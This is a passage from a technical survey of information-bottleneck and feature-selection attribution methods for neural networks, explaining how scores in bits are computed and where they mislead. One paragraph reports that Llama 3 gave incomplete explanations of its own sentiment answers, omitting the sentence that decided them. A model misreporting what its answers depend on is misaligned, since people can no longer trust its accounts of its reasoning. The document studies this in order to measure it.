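The guarantee does not hold for the intact network, as the two dogs in the first section showed. If each dog adds 3 to the logit for their breed, and the network predicts that breed whenever its logit is above 2, the bottleneck can block all information from one dog. That dog then scores zero even though it supplied half of the logit.

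The guarantee also does not apply directly to pixels. As with MIP-IN's feature maps, the features at a position depend partly on pixels outside the 8 by 8 pixel square beneath it. Blocking one position leaves its neighbours open, and they may carry information from the same pixels. A dark area in the enlarged heatmap therefore means only that the features at those positions were unnecessary, not that the network could do without that part of the photograph.

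Schulz and colleagues calculate λ with a sigmoid function, which never reaches exactly 0, and they extend the guarantee to regions that score close to zero. However, a thousandth of a bit in each feature would be invisible on a heatmap but would add up to 20 bits over a region that covers 5% of the features. A choice among 1,000 classes needs at most 9.97 bits, so the bound alone does not rule out that such a region carries all the information needed to choose the class.

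### Bits let through and bits about the output

L_I is an upper bound on I(R;Z), the information about the features that passes through the bottleneck. Schulz and colleagues describe their scores as the information that each region provides for the network's decision, but information about the output is a different quantity and usually much smaller.

A bottleneck can pass more bits than the output contains, even when both are computed exactly. The output of XOR is 1 bit, but a bottleneck must pass both inputs, 2 bits in total, to preserve it.

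In photographs, the information that passes through the noise is thousands of times more than the output can hold. Four pixels with 3 bits each, like those in the monkeys' faces, add up to more than the 9.97 bits that a prediction among 1,000 classes can hold. For ResNet-50 at β = 10/k, the average score was 0.098 per feature. Even if that figure is in bits and not nats, the total is about 39,000 bits, or nearly 4,000 times the limit for the output. Part of the excess arises because L_I counts correlated features separately. But an exact calculation would still show a large excess, because letting through enough of a face to recognise it also lets through its position, lighting and expression.

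The number of bits also depends heavily on β:

| β | Average score per feature | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

The score falls by a factor of more than five between the first and third rows, yet the network gets nearly every photograph right in both. A statement such as "this region provides 3 bits" is therefore incomplete without the value of β and the layer, and the claim that bits allow comparisons between models is too strong. Comparing two positions within one heatmap is safer because they share the same β, layer and target.

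### From a deep layer back to the pixels

Putting IBA's bottleneck directly on the input fails as a way to score individual input neurons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show why in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, using a photograph in which VGG-16 had to recognise a broom. As they moved the bottleneck from a deep layer towards the first one, the broom faded from the heatmap and the information spread evenly over the scene.

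They blame the approximation Q, which is reasonable for deep layers but poor near the input. Neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of one another, so L_I counts the same information many times, as it did for the 100 copied features. This overestimate leads the search to block more information, including information the prediction needs. Placing the bottleneck in a deep layer avoids this problem but produces a coarse map that IBA has to enlarge.

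Their method, InputIBA, starts deep and carries the result back to the pixels:

1. It runs ordinary IBA at a deep layer, which gives a mask and a distribution of noisy features, Z*.
2. It looks for a mask on the pixels, λ_G, together with a suitable noise, so that the noisy photographs produce the same distribution of deep features as Z*. A generator proposes the mask and noise while a second network tries to tell the resulting features from samples of Z*.
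3. It fits a final pixel mask Λ by minimising the cross-entropy plus an information term, as in IBA, but uses the result of the previous step as the reference distribution in place of Q.

The new reference changes what a pixel costs. For a pixel with value x, the divergence in nats becomes

ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + (Λ − λ_GΛ)²(x − μ)²/σ²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½.

With λ_G = 0, this is IBA's formula. For a pixel two standard deviations from its mean and Λ = 0.5, the count is 1.18 bits at λ_G = 0, 0.50 bits at λ_G = 0.5 and 0.04 bits at λ_G = 0.9. At λ_G = 1, the pixel adds 0 bits. Blocking pixels that feed the informative deep features therefore does little to reduce the bit count in the final search.

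This solves the problem of the vanishing broom but loses the absolute scale. The reference now contains much of the photograph being explained, so the divergence is no longer an upper limit on how much a pixel reveals to someone who has not seen the photograph. In IBA a divergence of zero means that a feature is blocked, but in InputIBA it can also mean that a pixel passes freely. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the mask Λ itself as the attribution, with values that run from 0 to 1 and are not in bits.

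InputIBA also works for networks without a spatial grid. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a recurrent network that reads a film review one word at a time. The network's internal state at each word also reflects earlier words, so IBA's scores for the internal states did not yield sensible scores for the words.

### How much noise a word tolerates

For language models, Guan and others (2019) measure how much noise can be added to each word before the network's internal representation of the sentence changes noticeably. If a little noise is enough to cause a noticeable change, the word carries a lot of information that the network uses.

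Noise tolerance has a natural logarithmic scale, because doubling the standard deviation of normal noise raises its entropy by 1 bit per dimension. A word that tolerates twice as much noise as another therefore preserves 1 bit less in each dimension of its vector. But the scale has no fixed zero, because a completely irrelevant word tolerates unlimited noise. Multiplying all the word vectors by ten would also raise every tolerance. IBA avoids both problems by replacing the signal with noise that matches each feature's mean and variance. An advantage of the tolerance measure is that it requires the network to preserve its original representation, whereas IBA lets the mask increase the probability of the target class.

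*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied IBA itself to language models. It keeps the noise and the bound, and sums the information over each token's features to get one score per token. Transformers have a milder form of the problem seen in recurrent networks. Each attention layer copies information between tokens, so the features at one token's position may also describe other words.

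### Explaining a match between image and text

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and their cosine similarity measures the match. There is no class label to put into the cross-entropy, so *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) uses each encoder's output as the target for the other. Its method, M2IB, puts a bottleneck in each encoder, which keeps the information that helps match the other encoder's vector.

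The cosine similarity replaces the cross-entropy in the loss. Wang and colleagues derive it by modelling the target vector as normally distributed around the noisy encoder's output. For vectors of length 1, the target's log-probability is then the cosine similarity plus a constant.

M2IB also changes the reference distribution Q. IBA uses each feature's own mean and variance, while M2IB uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every feature. The result is still an upper bound, since the derivation allows any Q, but the scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and its value in the image is 3. At λ = 0.5, IBA assigns it 0.46 bits. M2IB, with noise of variance 1, assigns it 2.08 bits, even though the value is typical for that feature.

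The noise variance in M2IB is adjustable, so a feature that carries no information about the image can still have a nonzero score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a fully blocked feature scores 0.46 bits because its noise is narrower than the reference distribution. Its score is zero only when the noise variance is 1.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that different settings produce different heatmaps. They also found that M2IB sometimes highlighted only part of an object, such as a section of a bridge, and that a smaller β enlarged the highlighted area. They suggest that CLIP may rely on only a few patterns in such images. We can't tell from the heatmap whether they are right, because a bottleneck that penalises information would also drop redundant parts of the bridge that CLIP uses.

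### A bottleneck without noise

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, tried to remove the dependence on β. They tested M2IB on captioned web images by keeping only the highlighted parts of each image. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.9 increased the average loss of similarity to the caption from 0.87 to 2.97. They also objected that the random noise makes the results vary between runs, and that M2IB cannot mark evidence against a match because a divergence is never negative. In one of their examples, M2IB highlighted a cat's face when the subject was a dog.

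Their Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB) does not search for a mask. A single number λ multiplies all the features z of a layer at once, and the noise variance shrinks to zero, which leaves λz. As λ goes from 1 to 0, the bottleneck closes. Each feature's score accumulates its effect on the objective along the way:

a_i = ∫₀¹ (∂I/∂z̃_i)(dz̃_i/dλ) dλ, with z̃ = λz.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the scores add up to I(z̃;Y) with the bottleneck open minus I(z̃;Y) with it closed. They describe this total as the information lost by closing the bottleneck.

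Without noise, multiplying the features by λ preserves all their information for any λ above 0 and removes it all at λ = 0. Halving every feature, for example, loses nothing, because doubling recovers it. For a normally distributed feature with a variance of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 6.64 bits pass at λ = 1 and 5.64 at λ = 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 instead, the figures are 13.29 and 12.29. Halving the feature removes about 1 bit in both cases, while the total grows without limit as the noise shrinks toward zero.

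To compute NIB, Zhu and colleagues substitute the cosine similarity for I, so the scores add up to the similarity for the full features minus the similarity when the layer outputs only zeros. If those similarities are 0.30 and 0.10, the scores sum to 0.20, which is a difference in similarity, not a number of bits. The theorem is the additive completeness of Integrated Gradients, applied to a hidden layer with a reference of zero.

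Wen and colleagues cite a proof that supports the cosine better than their own argument does. It shows that the best possible similarity function under CLIP's training objective is exactly the pointwise information between image and caption. In an ideal CLIP, a change in similarity, scaled as in training, would therefore correspond to a change in information. But the same proof shows that vectors of limited length cannot in general represent this function exactly. Zeroing a hidden layer also gives the later layers an input that did not occur in training, so even an ideal CLIP may not treat it as an unknown image.

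NIB achieves its practical aims of removing β, giving the same result every time and allowing negative scores. However, its results depend on the number of steps used to approximate the integral and on the choice of layer. For captions in the same web dataset, the loss of similarity rose from 0.21 with 5 steps to 0.47 with 20, although more steps should only make the integral more accurate. On ImageNet, the corresponding loss for text was about 2.4 at layers 3 and 6 and 0.42 at layer 9.

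### When the caption does not fit

If a caption describes something that is not in the image, M2IB and NIB still look for parts of the image that bring the two vectors closer together. Such mismatches are common in data from the web. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, cite a large collection of videos in which more than half of the captions did not match their clips.

The Tempered Information Bottleneck (TIB) starts from M2IB and adds a small network that predicts a variance σ²(x) for each pair. This variance sets the strength of the noise that replaces blocked features, and it also divides the term that rewards a good match. A penalty on the logarithm of the variance prevents the method from making the match term negligible by making every variance huge. For normally distributed errors, the best variance is the average squared error, so a pair with four times that error has its match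 term weighted a quarter as much. The penalty on information then has more influence, and the heatmap fades.

Huang and colleagues reduce this effect to keep training stable. They multiply the match and penalty terms by σ^(2α), with α between 0 and 1, and treat the factor as a constant when computing gradients. At α = 1, the factor would cancel the division completely, and every pair would count equally again.

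A high variance could also mean that a caption is correct but hard to match. To separate the two cases, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions in vaguer terms, so that "A busy bus station" became a transit hub with travellers boarding and waiting. The variance fell for these pairs as the optimisation continued but stayed high for captions with errors.

The paper's other tests partly support this explanation of why TIB works. Reversing the learned variances, so that unreliable pairs counted most, made results much worse for flawed captions and only moderately worse for correct ones. This suggests the variances track reliability. Replacing them with one fixed value gave a more mixed result. When only the highlighted parts were kept, the average loss of similarity grew three to four times as much for flawed captions as for correct ones, but the share of pairs with increased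 similarity fell by about 4 percentage points for both. So at least part of TIB's advantage for correct captions seems to come from something other than recognising mismatched pairs.

Per-pair noise makes bits even less comparable. If all pairs share one reference distribution, as in M2IB, a fully blocked feature gets a different score in each pair.

### Bottlenecks in several layers

NIB's dependence on the layer illustrates a general weakness of methods with a single bottleneck. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, object that attribution from one layer neglects evidence elsewhere in the decision process. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, which exchange information in every attention layer. By layer 9, the evidence from a patch may have moved to other positions,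 and a bottleneck at that layer would assign credit to those positions instead of the original patch.

CoIBA, the method of Hong and colleagues, covers layers 4 to 12 in the smaller transformers and 8 to 24 in the larger ones, according to their supplement. For each layer, it limits I(Z_l;Z_{l−1}), the information that the noisy features carry over from the previous layer, using the same kind of upper bound as IBA. Hong and colleagues claim that the discarded activations are unnecessary in every layer covered.

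That guarantee is stronger than IBA's, but it too shows only that the network can work without the discarded activations. The intact network may still use them. Patches can also exchange information before the first bottleneck, so the pixels at a low-scoring position may still affect the output. The layers form a chain, so the same bit may pass through all of them, and adding up the information from nine layers could count it nine times.

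### Bottlenecks trained with the model

All these methods add noise to a network that was trained without it. The alternative is to train the network with the bottlenecks in place. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this in a vision transformer by restricting what the attention layers can write, which controls how much information the patches exchange.

Murphy and Bassett put the bottlenecks on the inputs. Each input X_i, such as one column of a table, gets its own noisy encoding U_i, and the model sees only these encodings. Training minimises

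L_CE + β Σ_i I(U_i;X_i),

with an upper bound in place of each information term. The model learns to predict and at the same time learns which inputs are worth paying for. Raising β shows which ones it gives up first.

Unlike in IBA, a value of zero for I(U_i;X_i) means that the model receives no information about input i, so it cannot be using that input. The bits are also averages over the dataset, like the mutual information in the first section, and do not depend on a mask fitted to one photograph and one target class.

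The bit counts still measure how much information the model takes from each input, not how much that information tells us about the output. For XOR, the model needs 1 bit from each input to predict a 1-bit output. For copy, where both inputs carry the same bit, the penalty is lowest when the model takes the whole bit from one input and nothing from the other, and training may settle on either. A count of zero correctly shows that this particular model ignores that input, but another training run could produce a model that ignores the other one. The method also can't explain a network that already exists. It can't show why ResNet-50 recognised a locomotive, only how a different model, trained with a penalty on information, recognises one.

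## Selecting the most informative inputs

The noise bottlenecks of the previous section let a little of every input through. Another way to limit information is to show a few inputs in full and hide the rest. Learning to Explain (L2X), the method of Chen and colleagues, chooses which inputs to show for each case. From a film review, for example, it might pick the ten words that best reveal how a network classified the review. The amount of information in bits then applies to the whole set of words, and L2X only ranks the individual words.

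### Choosing k inputs for each case

For each input x, a *selector* chooses a set S of k inputs, whose values are x_S. Chen and colleagues want the selector that maximises I(X_S;Y), where Y is a label drawn from the network's softmax probabilities. According to their theorem, the best selector picks, for each x, the set S that minimises

E[ log₂ 1/p(Y|x_S) | x ].

Here p(Y|x_S) is the prediction given only the values x_S, and the average is over labels drawn from the network's prediction for the full input. The expression is the expected length of a message reporting the label in a code designed for p(Y|x_S). If the selector can show only one pixel of the AND network's input, the best choice is a black pixel whenever there is one, because a black pixel makes the label "dark" certain.

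In practice p(Y|x_S) is unknown, and there are too many sets to try. Choosing four patches out of 49 already allows 211,876 sets per image. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network, the *predictor* Q, which predicts the label from the selected inputs with zeros in place of the rest. Its average log-probability gives a lower bound,

I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y|X_S)],

so a weak predictor makes the selected inputs look less informative than they are.

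A set either contains an input or doesn't, which leaves gradient descent nothing to work with. L2X replaces this hard choice with smooth weights during training. If the selector gives input i the probability p_i, its weight is

C_i = exp[(log p_i + G_i)/τ] / Σ_j exp[(log p_j + G_j)/τ],

where each G_i is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. At a low temperature τ (Chen and colleagues use 0.1), one weight is usually close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Input i gets the largest weight with probability p_i. L2X draws k such lists of weights, keeps the largest weight for each input, and multiplies the inputs by the results. Two draws can land on the same input, so the set sometimes has fewer than k members. The weights change smoothly with p_i, which allows gradient descent to train the selector and the predictor together.

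After training, explaining a new case takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of evaluations of the network. On film reviews, the original network made the same prediction from ten selected words as from the full review in 90.8% of cases. Human readers who saw only those words agreed with the network in 84.4% of cases, compared with 83.3% for readers of whole reviews.

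INVASE, a method from 2019, uses the same pair of networks but does not fix k. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes its selector as choosing each input independently, with its own probability, under a penalty λ for each input shown. The selector can therefore choose two inputs for an easy case and ten for a hard one. INVASE keeps the choices discrete and estimates the gradient from the performance of sampled selections. A third network, which receives the full input, provides a baseline that makes this estimate less noisy.

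### How the choice can give away the answer

Jethani and colleagues noticed that this arrangement allows the selector to pass the class to the predictor without showing any evidence for it, which they call *encoding*. The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the class by itself. The predictor receives the masked input and can tell which positions are hidden. The two networks train together, and their objective rewards only correct predictions and short selections, so the predictor can learn any code that links positions to classes. The selector can then transmit the class through its choice of positions.

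XOR is an extreme example of this. Neither input, A or B, carries any information about the output on its own. But a selector can show A when the output is 1 and B when it is 0, and a predictor that has learned this code is always right. This is similar to the corner pixel in an earlier section, except that here which input is shown encodes the class, and the input's value is irrelevant.

By the formula, this selection carries a full bit. If the masked input reveals which inputs the selector chose, the information it holds about the output is

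I(S,X_S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|S).

The first term is the information in the choice of inputs, and the second is the additional information in their values. For XOR with this code, the choice carries 1 bit and the values add nothing.

Chen and colleagues' theorem describes a different quantity, because its p(Y|x_S) is a prediction from the selected values alone. By that measure, every one-input selection for XOR scores zero. During training, the predictor learns from the masked inputs that the selector produces, so it fits p(Y|x_S,S), which also depends on which inputs were selected. The training objective is still a lower bound on the information in the selection and the values together, but it can exceed the information in the values alone.

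The choice of which inputs to show can carry more than enough information to identify the label. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, while identifying a digit takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal selector shows at most one input if the label is a deterministic function of the input, there are no more classes than inputs, and the penalty grows with the number of inputs shown. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes from 150,528 input neurons easily meets the condition on the number of classes. The choice can also encode uncertain labels, because each pattern of positions can stand for a whole list of class probabilities. An MNIST image allows 307,721 patterns with at most two pixels shown.

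In practice, a selector can learn to encode the predicted class in its choice of inputs. In one demonstration, L2X classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from one selected pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. One pixel's brightness can't plausibly distinguish ten digits, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position.

Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest k that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's. This rule favours encoding because a code needs so few inputs, so the result doesn't show that L2X encodes this heavily in every application. In Chen and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the original network and human readers made the predictions, and neither had learned a code. Those tests have a different weakness, because a review with all but ten words blanked out is unlike anything in the network's training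 data.

### Inputs that decide which others matter

The same training also hides inputs that matter only because they determine which other inputs are relevant. Jethani and colleagues call these *control flow* features and give a medical example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, cardiac imaging helps predict whether the patient will die. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the cardiac image for one patient and the X-ray for another without ever showing troponin.

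A small "switch" network illustrates the problem. Its three inputs, A, B and C, are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network outputs A if C is 1 and B if C is 0. If the selector shows only the input being copied, A or B, the predictor can repeat that value and always be right. Showing C as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Someone who read only these explanations would conclude that C is irrelevant, even though changing C changes the output whenever A and B differ.

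Jethani and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the label comes from a decision tree whose leaves use distinct sets of inputs. At the optimum, joint training omits inputs that appear only in the branching decisions.

Chen and colleagues had tested L2X on a dataset with such a switch, where five inputs mattered in each case, and it outperformed the other methods. But they scored each method by the median rank of those five inputs. If a method ranks four of them at the top and the switch last, the median rank is still 3, the same as for a perfect ranking, so they could not tell from this score that the switch was missing.

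### A predictor trained on random subsets

Encoding requires a predictor that learns from the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues prevent this by training the predictor on random subsets that include each input with 50% probability. The random choice carries no information about the label, so the best the predictor can do is learn p(Y|x_S) for every set S. Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, applies this predictor to the inputs selected by any method and measures its accuracy. Their selection method, REAL-X, uses it to train a selector, with a penalty for each input shown, as in INVASE.

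They tested both on MNIST. BASE-X in the table is a control that optimises its selector like REAL-X but trains the predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from random guessing. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in how the predictor learns. BASE-X marked some of the 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none.

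In three synthetic datasets with 11 inputs, the last input acted as a switch: its sign determined which other inputs produced the label. REAL-X selected the switch every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. In theory, L2X and INVASE should never select it, because they are trained jointly. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and to the fixed k in L2X, which can allow it to select an extra input.

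Two radiologists ranked the regions that the four methods selected on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. This is good evidence that REAL-X selects medically relevant regions. It is weaker evidence about what a particular network uses, since the methods were predicting the diagnosis in the data rather than a network's output.

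The drawback is that one predictor has to handle every possible subset. On one of the synthetic datasets, 10.7% of the inputs that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues also checked EVAL-X against 2,048 models, one for each subset of the 11 inputs. EVAL-X underestimated the area under the ROC curve by at most 0.027, although this was enough to reverse the ranking of L2X and INVASE on one dataset.

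Nobody can repeat that check for 784 pixels. A random MNIST mask leaves about 392 pixels visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor almost never trains on images with only a few visible pixels and must extrapolate to very small selections. The 11.4% may therefore understate how much one pixel reveals, though not by enough to explain L2X's 96.0%.

### What counts as encoding

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that EVAL-X can still give high scores to selections that reveal nothing about a network's reasoning. From each film review, they selected the words most typical of the label the network had predicted. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with ten words and 92.4% with 100, almost the same as the network's own 92.5%. The selected words are valid input for EVAL-X because they are real evidence about the review.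 But if a review contained both "great" and "terrible", the selection would include only the word that fits the label, whichever one the network relied on.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition that covers these cases. Let E_S be 1 if the selector chose the set S for this input and 0 otherwise. A selection method encodes if, for some set S that it really chooses and a range of values x_S with positive probability, E_S and Y are dependent once x_S is known. In other words, someone who already knows the values still learns something about the output from the fact that the selector chose them. If a method does not encode, then

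p(Y|x_S, S chosen) = p(Y|x_S),

and the values shown contain everything the explanation reveals about the output.

In the switch network, suppose an observer knows only that A is 1. The output is then 1 with probability ¾. If the observer also learns that the selector chose A, which it does only when C is 1, the output must be 1. The selection therefore encodes, even though it always shows the value that the network copied. A selector that always shows the same input can't encode, because its choice carries no information about the case.

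Puli and colleagues use this definition to examine methods for scoring explanations. Two of them, ROAR and FRESH, measure how well the unselected inputs predict the output, and give the highest score when those inputs don't predict it at all. In the switch network, removing the copied input leaves no information about the output, so the encoding selection gets the highest score.

EVAL-X does better because its highest possible score requires the selected values to give the same prediction as the full input, so the choice of inputs can't add any information. Puli and colleagues call this *weak detection*, because it guarantees only that the best explanation overall doesn't encode. If explanations must be short, they may not be able to reach that score. With one input allowed in the switch network, showing the value of the copied input scores 0.585 bits, compared with 0.189 for always showing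 A and zero for always showing C. The selection that encodes therefore scores higher under EVAL-X than the two that don't.

REAL-X has the same weakness because it optimises the same score. In the switch network, when A and B differ, showing C as well as the copied input raises the score by 0.415 bits, so the selector includes C only if the penalty λ is below that amount.

Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

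STRIPE-X = E[log p(Y|x_S)] − α E[I(E_S;Y|x_S)].

The second term is zero exactly when the method does not encode. It is 0.311 bits for the copied input in the switch network, so with any α above about 1.9, the encoding selection scores lower than every selection that does not encode.

The comparison of the scores used images made of four patches. The two left patches were coloured, and the two right patches each showed a cat or a dog. The colour of the top left patch determined which right patch gave the label. Higher is better for every score in the table, and the last two columns are in nats.

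| Patches shown | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant animal only | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the likely class | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position gives the class | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

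Only a selection that encodes can score below −H(Y), which is −0.69 here. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selections below that value. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it learned to show the relevant animal without the colour on every image.

STRIPE-X is guaranteed to detect any given encoding method if α is large enough, but the required value grows as the encoding gets fainter, so no fixed α detects every case. A large α also magnifies errors in estimating the penalty, which can give a poor score to a method that doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 throughout.

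Language models can produce encoding explanations of their own answers. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked it for the sentiment and all the words the answer depended on. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The explanations scored −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69.

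A related problem arises when the selector knows the correct label. Suppose two sensors each match a binary label 80% of the time, with independent errors. Together they carry 0.461 bits about the label. A selector that knows the label can show a correct sensor whenever one exists, and a predictor that treats the single reading as 80% reliable then scores 0.598 bits. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a selector without access to the label can't outperform the full input in this way. Access to the label probably also helps explain why IBA's masks, which the search fitted to the correct class, raised ResNet-50's accuracy so far above its normal level.

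### A small set that keeps the output stable

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, avoid the trained predictor altogether. For one input x, they keep the values in S, fill the other positions with random values, and feed the result x̃ to the original network. If Φ is the network's score for a class, the *distortion* is

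D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(x̃))² ],

and the aim is to find the smallest set whose distortion stays below a limit ε. The terms come from data compression, where the rate is the length of the compressed message. Here the rate is the number of inputs kept, not a number of bits. *Zorro* (2021) applies the same idea to networks that work on graphs, and selects nodes as well as features.

The original network was never trained with a selector, so it can't have learned a code, but the explanations can still encode in Puli and colleagues' sense. If the switch network's output only has to stay the same with probability ¾, fixing the copied input is enough, and the explanation leaves out C. With a stricter requirement, the smallest set includes C whenever A and B differ. The result also depends on the removal rule, because replacing pixels with independent random values turns a photograph into an image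 unlike any in the network's training data.

Finding the smallest set is extremely hard. Macdonald and colleagues consider networks with binary inputs and outputs, and ask whether some set of at most k inputs keeps the output the same with probability at least δ. For ½ ≤ δ < 1, this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. There are exponentially many sets to consider, and checking even one exactly requires counting over all the ways to fill in the remaining inputs.

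An approximate answer would be good enough in practice, but finding one is also hard. Keeping all d inputs gives a set at most d times as large as necessary. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1/2, for example, rules out a guarantee of √d. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. If some assignment makes the formula true, a small set of inputs keeps the network's output stable. If none does, only a very large set will. An algorithm that could reliably tell these cases apart would solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

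Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, show that random sampling can check a set efficiently if the answer may be wrong for sets whose probability lies just below δ. But approximating the size of the smallest set remains just as hard. The hardness results concern worst-case networks built to be difficult, so they don't rule out an efficient method for the networks that people actually train. The information bottleneck has a similar problem, since finding an optimal bottleneck is NP-hard in general (*The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, 2026).

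Macdonald and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. They give every input a weight s_i between 0 and 1 and mix its value with noise, as IBA later did inside a network. They then use gradient descent to minimise D(s) + λ Σ s_i, which penalises the sum of the weights instead of a bound on information. To avoid running the network on thousands of noisy copies, they estimate the mean and variance of each layer's values from those of the previous layer, treating the values as normally distributed. They report that the method outperformed established ones on two image datasets, especially when explanations had to be small. The weights have no unit, and the inputs with large weights are not guaranteed to be close to the smallest sufficient set.

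## Why the quantities are hard to estimate in deep networks

The exact scores in the earlier sections came from small networks with known probabilities. For a real network, a researcher has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of photographs. Sometimes the quantity of information isn't finite.

### When the true value is infinite

Suppose an input x is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a network outputs y = x. If we divide the range of each into n equal bins, the bin of x determines the bin of y, so the binned variables share log₂ n bits, which is 3.32 bits for 10 bins and 9.97 bits for 1,000. The mutual information between continuous variables is the upper limit of the values that binning can give. Here it is infinite, because log₂ n grows without bound as n increases.

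*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the information is also infinite whenever the input and output are continuous variables and the output depends continuously on the input. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that the information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or a leaky ReLU. Their theorem doesn't cover ordinary ReLU units, which turn a whole range of inputs into zero, but a ReLU unit that is active over part of the range still passes on infinite information. The information about a class label stays finite because it can't exceed the label's entropy.

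For a logit, this rules out two of the three scores from the second section. An input's marginal score can be finite because the other inputs act as noise, as in the microphone example, where x₁ alone carries 0.5 bits. Once an observer knows the other inputs, that noise is gone, so the conditional score is infinite for any input that still varies continuously and changes the logit smoothly. The Shapley score is also infinite because its average includes the conditional score.

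For digital photographs, the information is finite because each colour value has a limited number of levels, but the result is hardly more useful. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers inputs from a finite set and a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh. For almost every choice of weights, each input produces a different pattern of activations, even in a layer with very few neurons. The information between the input and any layer is therefore H(X), the entropy of the input, before and after training.

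### A finite number from bins or noise

Rounding the activations into bins or adding noise to them can give an informative finite number, but both make the activations less precise than the network's real ones, and the answer depends on how much precision is lost. If a normally distributed value with variance 1 passes through a layer unchanged, the information is 0.5 bits with noise of standard deviation 1, 3.33 bits with 0.1 and 6.64 bits with 0.01. For the uniform input above, 30 bins give 4.91 bits and 100 bins give 6.64. Computers also round numbers, but Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, note that single precision corresponds to roughly 2³² bins per unit.

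The measured information can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Saxe and colleagues consider a network that multiplies its input x by w₁ to get a hidden value, then multiplies that by w₂ to get the output. If x is normally distributed with variance 1 and noise of variance 1 is added to the hidden value, the hidden value holds ½ log₂(1 + w₁²) bits about the input. This is 0.5 bits for w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, but 3.33 bits for w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 1, although both networks output 10x.

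The data processing inequality can also fail. In the network with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, the noisy hidden value carries 0.5 bits about the input, but the output with the same amount of noise carries 3.33 bits, so the second layer appears to create information. This happens because the noise is added only for the analysis and the hidden value's noise never reaches the output, so the noisy output is not computed from the noisy hidden value.

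IBA avoids some of this because it matches the noise to each feature's variance and the later layers actually receive the noisy features. The bits it reports therefore describe a well-defined noisy network rather than the network that made the original prediction.

### The dispute over compression

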